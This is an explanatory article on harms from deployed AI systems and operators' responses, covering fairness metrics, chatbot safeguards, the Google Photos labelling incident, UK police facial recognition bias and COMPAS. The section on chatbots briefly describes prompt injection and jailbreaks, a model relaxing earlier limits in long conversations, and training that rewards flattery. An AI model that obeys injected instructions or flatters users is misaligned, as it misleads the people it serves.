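# Harmful outputs of deployed AI systems and the responses of their operators

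## How deployed AI systems cause harm and how fairness is measured

A deployed AI system is one that an organisation uses on real people or opens to the public, rather than one that researchers only test. Such systems screen job applicants, match faces for the police, select benefit claims for investigation and answer questions from hundreds of millions of users. Some of them have put insulting labels on photographs of Black people, given one group worse scores than another, praised Hitler, made sexual images of real people, or encouraged users in a mental health crisis to harm themselves.

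A system's operator is the organisation that runs it, and its developer is the organisation that built or trained it. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. An employer that buys screening software is only an operator. When the software rejects applicants for a bad reason, the employer and the vendor can each blame the other.

Most deployed AI systems are either classifiers or generative systems. A classifier takes a photograph, a job application or a tax record and returns a label or a score. A generative system, such as a chatbot or an image generator, produces new text or pictures in response to a request. The two go wrong in different ways. Researchers devised the standard measures of fairness for classifiers, and these measures often have no clear meaning for a chatbot.

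### What counts as harm

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, define AI harm as a setback to the interests of a person or group that results from an AI system's design, deployment or use. They take the definition from earlier work by Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark. Under this definition, a system can cause harm even if it works as planned and nobody meant any harm. An applicant rejected by a hiring system has suffered a setback even if the rejection was correct, so a finding of harm does not settle whether anyone did wrong. *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a paper on harms from forecasting, treats this as a general difficulty, because harm depends on contested ideas of rights, duties and responsibility, and definitions of it can easily be circular.

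Fairness researchers usually divide harms to groups into allocative and representational harms, following work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. An allocative harm wrongly denies a person or group something important, such as a job or a benefit, or wrongly subjects them to something serious, such as an arrest. A representational harm occurs when an output demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, whether or not a decision follows from it. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes the damage as a change in what people believe about the group, and therefore in its standing in society.

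*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a search engine that can cause both allocative and representational harm. It shows adverts about criminal records more often when someone searches for an African American name. The harm is allocative if lenders then discriminate against loan applicants with such names. Even if no lender ever sees the adverts, they spread a racial stereotype, which is a representational harm.

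Some harms neither withhold an opportunity nor demean a group, such as when a chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 computing papers and adds three categories to these two: poor quality of service, harms between people, and harms to society at large.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

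A developer starts with records of past cases. Each record holds some features (income, address, the pixels of a photograph) and a label that gives the outcome to predict, called the target. A training algorithm searches for a function that reproduces the labels from the features as closely as possible. Given a new case, the function returns a score, often a probability. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. A person or another program then acts on the flag, perhaps using other information as well.

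Harm can enter at each of these steps. The records may leave people out. Suresh and Guttag cite ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Classifiers trained on it were worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from India and Pakistan. Even a representative sample does not remove the problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the examples.

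A system may also be trained to predict a poor target. Databases seldom record what the operator wants to know, so developers use a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes, painkiller prescriptions in place of pain, or grades in place of success at college. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than others, the same amount of crime produces more arrests there, and the system rates its residents as riskier. This may lead to more patrols and more arrests.

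Suresh and Guttag use two hypothetical engineers to show why the distinction matters. Both engineers' problems could be called "biased data", but that description doesn't help fix either one. The first engineer finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, so he also collects more records of women, but the results don't change. His labels are ratings by human assessors, and if the assessors underrated women, adding more of their ratings reproduces the same bias.

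Deleting race or sex from the records seldom solves this, because other features, called proxy variables, carry the same information. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the American zip code as an example of a proxy for race and income. It also cites complaints from married couples that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. This does not answer the complaint, because a system that does not use gender can still treat women worse through proxies.

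Accurate data can also cause harm. Women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and an image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would have been accurate but would have reinforced a stereotype. Google changed its results to show more women. Whether it should have done so is a question about values that cannot be resolved by better measurement.

After a system is trained, someone sets the threshold, which determines how many people it flags and with what mix of errors, and then someone decides how to use it. Courts have used tools built to predict future crime to help set the length of sentences. That is a different task, and good test results at predicting crime don't guarantee that a tool will do it well.

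### Counting a classifier's errors

A hypothetical insurer uses a system to flag claimants for fraud investigation. Of its 200 claimants, 40 have filed false claims. The system flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | 30 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 40 |
| Honest claim | 20 (false positives, FP) | 140 (true negatives, TN) | 160 |
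| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The common measures are ratios of these cells:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 20/160 = 12.5%. This is the share of honest claimants whom the system flags.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP) = 10/40 = 25%. This is the share of false claims that it misses.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP) = 30/50 = 60%. This is the share of flags that are right.
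- Demographic parity holds when the flagged share, (TP + FP) / everyone, is the same for every group. Here that share is 50/200, or 25%, so a second group would need 25% as well.

The base rate, the share of people for whom the outcome is true, is 40/200, or 20%. Accuracy is 170/200, or 85%, but a system that flagged nobody would still be 80% accurate.

In this example, an honest claimant has a one in eight chance of being investigated, and 40% of flagged files belong to honest claimants. Both figures count the same 20 people, but the first is a share of all honest claimants and the second is a share of all flagged files. A company under criticism can quote whichever figure makes its system look better.

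Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the insurer raises it, so that the system flags only 25 people, 20 of them correctly. The false positive rate falls to about 3% and the positive predictive value rises to 80%, but the system now misses half of the false claims. Suresh and Guttag point out that the police may care most about the people a system misses, while the communities they police care most about wrongful flags.

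To test for fairness, an evaluator fills in a table like this for each group and compares the results. If the false positive and false negative rates are equal across groups, the system has error-rate balance, also called equalised odds. Demographic parity requires only that the system flag the same share of each group, so an operator could satisfy it by flagging people in one group at random. Suresh and Guttag think demographic parity may make sense in hiring but would be wrong in medicine, where sex and race can affect what a symptom means. These measures generally conflict when base rates differ between groups, so an operator usually can't satisfy all of them at once. This conflict was central to the dispute over the American risk score COMPAS.

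### How a developer assembles a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. This first stage of training is called pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released in September, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models among the pretraining material.

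A pretrained model continues text and carries over the associations in the text it was trained on. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study from OpenAI, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) give an odd example from an early version of GPT-4o-mini. Asked what 44:4 is, the model gave a user named Melissa a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony an answer about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both users the answer 11. One pair of replies proves nothing, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows the kind of association that later training has to remove.

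That later training has two main parts. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people rate or rank answers, and the process rewards the model for producing answers like those they preferred. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports a criticism that the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, may hide bad behaviour without eliminating it. Raters can also introduce harm, because the training rewards flattery if they prefer answers that flatter them.

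The remaining parts operate while people are using the chatbot. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It can be short, anyone with access can edit it in minutes, and it affects every user at once. Anthropic tested the same model with and without the prompt it uses on its own website. The share of harmless replies to harmful requests rose from 94.67% without the prompt to 99.53% with it. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that the model handled appropriately rose from 60% (±14 points) to 94% (±7 points). A business that builds a product on the bare model does not get this prompt, and Anthropic urges such customers to write their own. Other instructions could presumably make a model's replies more harmful to a similar degree.

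Many chatbots also search the web or a database and add what they find to the text the model reads. This usually makes answers more accurate, but it also makes them depend on the source. A chatbot can repeat a joke or a falsehood from a web page as advice. Attackers can also hide instructions in a page or an email, a technique called prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers had 15 attempts at each scenario. They succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27% for OpenAI's previous model.

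Some users write prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get around a model's training. Long conversations are also a risk. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed limits it had set earlier in a conversation.

The last part is the output filter, a separate check that can block or replace an answer before anyone sees it. Operators often screen requests the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes smaller AI systems that check for barred biology requests and harmful replies. When they detect one, they pass the request to a model with less knowledge of biology. The filters also flag harmless questions, which the company accepts because it thinks misuse could be catastrophic.

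People may also use a chatbot in ways its operator did not intend, as when a child uses a service for adults or a manager asks it whom to dismiss. Eloundou and colleagues note that OpenAI's policies prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about people's safety, rights or well-being. An operator can enforce such a rule only to the extent that it can see what users are doing.

### Measuring a chatbot

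Calculating a false positive rate requires a yes-or-no output, a true answer to compare it with, and a defined set of people. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains rashes and writes bedtime stories has none of these. Anthis and colleagues put the most emphasis on the lack of a defined set of people. Evaluators can check a tool that predicts reoffending against the population of one jurisdiction, but a general model serves many populations for many purposes, and fairness in one use may require information that fairness in another forbids. For example, a lender should ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know a patient's. Anthis and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses in the strict sense. That seems right for their definitions, but evaluators can still measure a lot in any particular use.

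Evaluators measure how often a model gives harmful replies to a fixed set of test prompts. Anthropic's set covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The company also counts refusals of harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Adding the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's rate of these refusals from 0% to 0.34%.

These failure rates are useful for comparing versions of a model under the same test, but they are a poor guide to how many people a chatbot harms. OpenAI builds its tests from conversations in which earlier models did badly and runs them without the safeguards outside the model, so a 5% failure rate would not mean that one in twenty ordinary conversations goes wrong. Anthropic counts some replies that discourage drug use as failures because they include practical detail.

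The other common method is to change only the person's group and see whether the reply changes. It comes from experiments on employers. In one American study, fictitious applications with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. Eloundou and colleagues replayed real opening messages to ChatGPT under different user names and used a language model to judge whether each pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. They subtracted pairs that ran against the stereotype to cancel out chance. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in under 0.1% of pairs overall, but in more than 2% of stories by an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Across four models and several tasks, the bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning. The judging model's ratings matched those of human raters well on gender but less well on race, so the racial results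 are weaker evidence.

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a test for bias has to allow for that variation. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an audit in which one clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of exact repeats. They measured this variation first, then gave 24 configurations of 17 models the same pain cases with the patient's race and sex varied, by label or by name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Depending on the model, the same reference patient, a white man, received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of replies. Their smaller first study could not rule out racial gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, so for those decisions the result shows only that no bias was detected.

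*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) did find bias in other decisions. Including race and gender in a scenario shifted GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 logits on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, and answers were systematically more favourable for some groups. The shift for the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B was 1.34 logits. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different tasks and mostly different models, and a shift in the odds may not change the reply. But finding no bias in pain treatment decisions doesn't show that there is none in hiring or lending.

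All these tests count outputs. For representational harm, *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's behaviour from its effects on the world. A laboratory can record the behaviour, but establishing the effects requires evidence about what happened to people.

### What an operator can do about it

Operators have fairly few ways to respond once a harmful output comes to light. The examples below come from incidents that Xiao and colleagues collected, except for the two concerning Anthropic and the invented rollback.

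| Response | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Acknowledges, explains or apologises | Air Canada acknowledged that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised an update |
| Output filter | Adds a check that blocks or replaces output | Anthropic diverts barred biology requests to another model |
| Changed instructions | Rewrites the system prompt | Anthropic added wording on self-harm before launching Fable 5.1, which partly fixed the fault |
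| Retraining | Trains the model again on different data or targets | LinkedIn used more diverse names to reduce gender bias in a name-prediction algorithm |
| Rollback | Restores the version that ran before a harmful change | A company reinstates last month's chatbot after a bad update |
| Restricted access | Limits who may use the system, or for what | Synthesia, an AI video company, limited content creation to verified business customers |
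| Withdrawal | Takes the system or feature out of service, for a time or for good | FaceApp dropped a "hot" photo filter that reinforced racist beauty standards |
| Compensation | Pays or refunds the people it harmed | General Information Services provided $10.5 million over inaccurate background checks |
| Contesting the charge | Denies the harm, or blames someone else | Tesla released a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash |

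Adding a filter or a new instruction is quick but does not change the model's underlying tendencies. Retraining can change them, but it works only if the developer has found the real fault, as the engineer with the hiring model discovered. Rollback requires an earlier version without the problem, so it cannot fix a flaw present from the start. Statements, payments and denials do not change the system, although compensation is the only response in the table that gives the injured people anything.

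Popchanovska and colleagues use a scheme from crisis communication research that sorts a company's public replies into denying the problem, diminishing it, and rebuilding trust through apology or payment. They argue that denial can prolong harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need to act. That is fair as a general warning, though a company that contests a false charge does no harm.

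Evidence on how often operators choose each response comes from incident databases, which draw mostly on news reports. Popchanovska and colleagues caution that a reported response does not show that the operator carried it out, or that it worked. To find out, someone has to test the system again after the response, which outsiders can do with a public chatbot but usually not with software inside a welfare office.

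## Image recognition that fails on darker-skinned people

In May 2015 Google released Google Photos, an app that sorts a user's pictures by what they show. On 28 June Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, found that the app had correctly labelled his brother's graduation but had labelled a series of pictures of Alciné and a friend at a concert "gorilla". In WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, Alciné pointed out that people have long used the word to describe Black people. The label caused representational harm because it matched an old racist insult, though nobody lost a job or a loan.

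Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter. A Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, replied within an hour and a half, according to NDTV's *Google App Mislabels Black People as Gorillas*. Google apologised and tried to fix the algorithm, but *Google apologizes photos app tags two black people gorillas* reports that the company eventually removed the gorilla label. Users could also no longer search for gorillas.

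According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google blamed its training data, which had included too few photographs of Black people. Zunger also mentioned poor analysis of skin tones and lighting, and said the software had once tagged people of all races as dogs. The company promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces and on which words to avoid when labelling photographs of people.

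Google's removal of the "gorilla" label was supposed to be temporary. Wired later found that Google had not solved the problem and had just stopped returning the label, even for pictures of gorillas, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*. Eight years after the incident, reporters tested Google Photos again with 44 images for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, though the images included all of them. Apple's photo app also missed most primates.

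Google has since built a new search for the app around Gemini, its family of AI models. After users complained, it agreed to add a switch that lets them return to the older search, as Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) reported in March. It is unclear whether either version now finds gorillas.

Blocking a label filters the system's output. It stops that one insult completely, which retraining cannot guarantee. It also inconveniences few users, because most don't need to search their photos for gorillas. This may be why the block outlasted big improvements in image recognition, since even a very rare mistake of this kind would be unacceptable to the company.

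The block doesn't fix the classifier's other mistakes, though. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch found that a Google image-labelling service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun", and Google apologised for that too (*Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*). In 2021 Facebook mistakenly asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates" (Michigan Public, 2021). A block also makes a system harder to check, because an outsider can't tell whether the classifier behind it would still make the original mistake.

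### Gender Shades and the tests that followed

One bad label is little evidence of how often a system fails, or on whom. To measure that, an evaluator needs enough pictures of each group. Many of the face datasets that researchers used in the 2010s consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well on them overall and still do badly on darker-skinned women.

For *Gender Shades*, an audit published in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a more balanced collection of faces from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They graded each face on a skin-type scale that dermatologists use, then ran the photographs through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women and very few on lighter-skinned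 men.

In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit with the same three companies and added Amazon and Kairos. The original three companies' products now made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, while Amazon's and Kairos's did much worse. This suggests that public criticism pushed the named companies to improve, and that the whole industry had not improved at the same pace. The evidence is not conclusive, because the first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so there is no record of how much their products had improved.

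The American standards agency NIST then ran a much larger test, of 189 algorithms from 99 companies on 18.27 million images. According to Privacy SOS, NIST also found that the algorithms had particular trouble with the faces of darker-skinned women. Large gaps remain in newer systems. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites research on the best-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positives were 358 times more frequent among West African women older than 65 than among Eastern European men between 35 and 50. These two groups are far apart in the results, and a ratio this large is possible even when both error rates are low.

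*Gender Shades* tested software that guesses a person's sex. Police use software that tries to identify people, and a mistake can make someone a suspect, an allocative harm.

### How British police search custody photographs

British police forces share the Police National Database, which includes about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. Forces run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The Home Office is the ministry responsible for policing, and it buys the software. A search has four steps:

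1. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, known as the probe image. It may come from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell camera or social media.
2. Software from the company Cognitec compares the face with the custody photographs and gives each comparison a similarity score.
3. The software returns the highest-scoring photographs as a list of candidates. If the police have set a threshold, it leaves out any photograph that scores below it.
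4. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image by eye and passes any likely match to an investigator, who must look for other evidence.

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The test database held about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

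The researchers ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in all but three. But without a threshold the software always returns someone, even when the person searched for is not in the database, so the researchers ran another 3,914 searches for such people. In this test, the false positive rate is the share of those searches that returned anyone.

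| Threshold | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Right person found (all groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 99.8% |

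The first six columns of percentages are false positive rates. The last column is the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database.

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a wrong candidate in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database and 0.1% of such searches for White women. Press reports described this as an almost 100-fold difference. The gap is real, but the ratio is unreliable because the rate for White women is so close to zero. The ratio also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.70 it falls to about five, even though the software is wrong far more often for Black women, in 71.6% of searches.

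The rate varied with sex and age as well as race. At 0.80, it was 0.4% for Black men, lower than for Asian men or women. The rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

A false match happens when the most similar stranger in the database scores above the threshold. The Cognitec software tends to give two unrelated Black women a higher similarity score than two unrelated White women. In 38.5% of searches for Black women who were not in the database, at least one stranger scored above 0.75. For White women, the figure was 3.2%. The police can therefore apply the same threshold to everyone and still get very different error rates.

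To keep false positives at about 10%, an operator would need a threshold of about 0.80 for Black women but only between 0.70 and 0.75 for White women. Separate thresholds would make the rates more equal, but they would require officers to guess an unknown person's race and sex and treat the search differently because of it.

NPL measured these differences but did not explain them. One likely cause is a shortage of training examples from some groups, the explanation Google gave in 2015. The age of the software probably contributed too. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using a version from 2020, and Cognitec had since updated it several times, with better results in NIST's tests.

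The people at risk from a false match are those with a photograph in the database, since any of them could appear on the list of candidates. Most candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. NPL estimated what would happen if the police searched for each group in proportion to arrests, with a threshold of 0.70. Based on its arrest figures, Black women would be the subject of about 1% of searches but make up 9% of the wrong top candidates. The corresponding figures would be 7% and 27% for Asian men, and 69% and 29% for White men. NPL also notes that the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

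In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the overall false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.2%, while the share of searches that found the right person fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. Raising it to 0.90 removed the remaining false positives, but the system then missed about 8% of the people who were in the database. The miss rate also differed between groups, at 17% for Black men and 1% for Asian men. A missed match does no direct harm to the person in the picture, but it may leave a crime unsolved.

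### The police raise the threshold and lower it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces, ordered a higher threshold for potential matches, then reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes these events using the council's own documents. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of too few leads.

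According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex. The forces objected that it had ruined "a once effective tactic". Their objection has some merit, because a candidate on a list is only a lead, at least two people are supposed to check it, and a missed lead could leave a dangerous offender free. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

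Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches waste police time as well as harming the people identified. The civil liberties group Liberty (2025) objected that the police had continued to roll out a system they knew was biased. Some officials who oversee police forces also expressed concern about how the technology had gone into operational use (Preston, Lowe and colleagues, *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*). Oversight bodies called for outside scrutiny, saying that policing "cannot be left to mark its own homework" (Biometric Update, *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*).

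The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many correct leads the police lost in exchange for less bias. Pictures from real investigations are often blurred or taken at a bad angle, which can give even a true match a low score, so the higher threshold may have discarded many good leads. It may instead have discarded mostly strangers, because the real database is about 100 times larger than the one NPL used, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. The police could have found out by checking how many earlier leads had turned out to be right. Wilding and Boffey report no such count, and without one the decision to lower the threshold rested on weak evidence.

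The Home Office knew of the bias before the regulator or the public did. Its tests in 2022 had found more false positives for women than for men. NPL began sharing its findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers heard about them in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about a week before the results became public. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

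The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, however, the software at the police's setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In NPL's results, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, about one in ten of the test searches for a Black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong candidate, and at lower thresholds the rate was much higher. If the police were using a threshold in that range, the Home Office understated the problem when it said that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

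Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by in real time, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that the force did so before a regulator's audit.

### A replacement algorithm and an inspection

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of it with the same set of photographs. Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's. The lowest score for a true match was 3,981 and the highest for two different people was 3,051, so any threshold between those scores produced no errors for any group.

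Below that range, some differences reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women. NPL found the difference by age statistically significant at that setting, but not the differences by race. With only 401 volunteers, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even so, the improvement on Cognitec is large. At a threshold where Idemia's overall false positive rate was 2%, the rates for Black and White women were 3.8% and 1.1%.

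The Home Office's description of these results has become less careful. In February 2026 a minister, Lord Hanson, told Parliament that the police could use the new algorithm at settings with no statistically significant bias, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2026). By November the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

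The February wording is closer to what NPL found. Most of the test pictures were of good quality, and the database was small. With blurred pictures and 19 million photographs, some true matches may score lower than some false ones. Every threshold would then produce some errors, and the police would again have to choose between false matches and missed ones. Testing under real conditions could show how serious this problem is.

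The replacement has also taken longer than planned. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in use during 2026. In November 2026 it said forces could begin introducing it in 2027. In the meantime, the police have reissued their guidance and training to remind users to check every match by eye and look for other evidence. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the searches.

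The inspectorate published its findings on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did too little to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, which make matches less reliable. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

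These findings weaken the police's main defence, that trained people catch the software's mistakes. They also make the lack of reported wrongful arrests less reassuring. Police do not always record their use of the system, as CaraComp notes from the same inspection, so it can be impossible to find out later why someone became a suspect. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes people who should no longer be in the database to false matches.

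According to CaraComp, the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the higher threshold and 14% under it. The figures may not cover exactly the same searches, but nothing in them suggests that the police have gone back to a stricter setting.

The government now plans to regulate the technology by law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent oversight body with powers to monitor the police and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. The government also intends to make clear that police technologies must be independently tested for bias by age, sex and race. A force that knew its threshold produced biased results would then have to justify the threshold to someone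 outside the police.

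## COMPAS and the dispute over fair risk scores

Courts, jails and probation services in the United States use software to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. The best-known product is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from Northpointe, now called equivant. A wrongly high score can help keep someone in jail before trial or lead a judge to deny them probation, which is an allocative harm.

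In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk about twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. The data supported both claims because the two sides were measuring different things. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness.

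### What COMPAS scores and who uses it

COMPAS draws on a person's criminal file and an interview. The full questionnaire has 137 questions, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft evaluation for a New Mexico jail. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the questions identify needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and do not affect the risk scores. The score for violent reoffending has only five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with education or work, current age, and age at first arrest. Race is not one of them, but several could act as proxies for it.

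The software combines the inputs using weights that the company keeps secret. It then ranks the result against a reference group to give a score from 1 to 10. A score of 8 means the person's result falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of that group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what treatment to offer. Courts adopted it later. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and judges in Wisconsin saw the scores at sentencing. Part of its appeal was that judges without such a tool often relied on intuition.

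### ProPublica's study of Broward County

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, called the software biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. For the main comparison they used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up.

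A defendant counted as reoffending if the police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period used in Northpointe's own guide. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. The reporters treated both medium and high scores as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, supervision agencies took more interest in them than in low scores.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
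|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants had received a higher score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The opposite error, a low score for someone who did reoffend, was much more common for white defendants. When the reporters counted only high scores as a flag, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. On the separate scale for violent crime, the rates were 38% and 18%. Only about a fifth of the people flagged on that scale were later arrested for a violent crime.

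These figures measure how often the scores were wrong. The analysis did not estimate how often a score changed a judge's decision, so 45% is not the share of these defendants who stayed in jail needlessly.

### Northpointe's reply and the criticisms of the method

Northpointe reanalysed the data, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejects the conclusion of racial bias. The company bases its argument on the reoffending rates of defendants with higher scores, which were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A judge can therefore read a higher score in much the same way whatever the defendant's race, a property researchers call predictive parity. A related standard, calibration, requires that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp tested the data against this standard and found no racial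 bias in the predictions, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Institute, Bechtel's employer.

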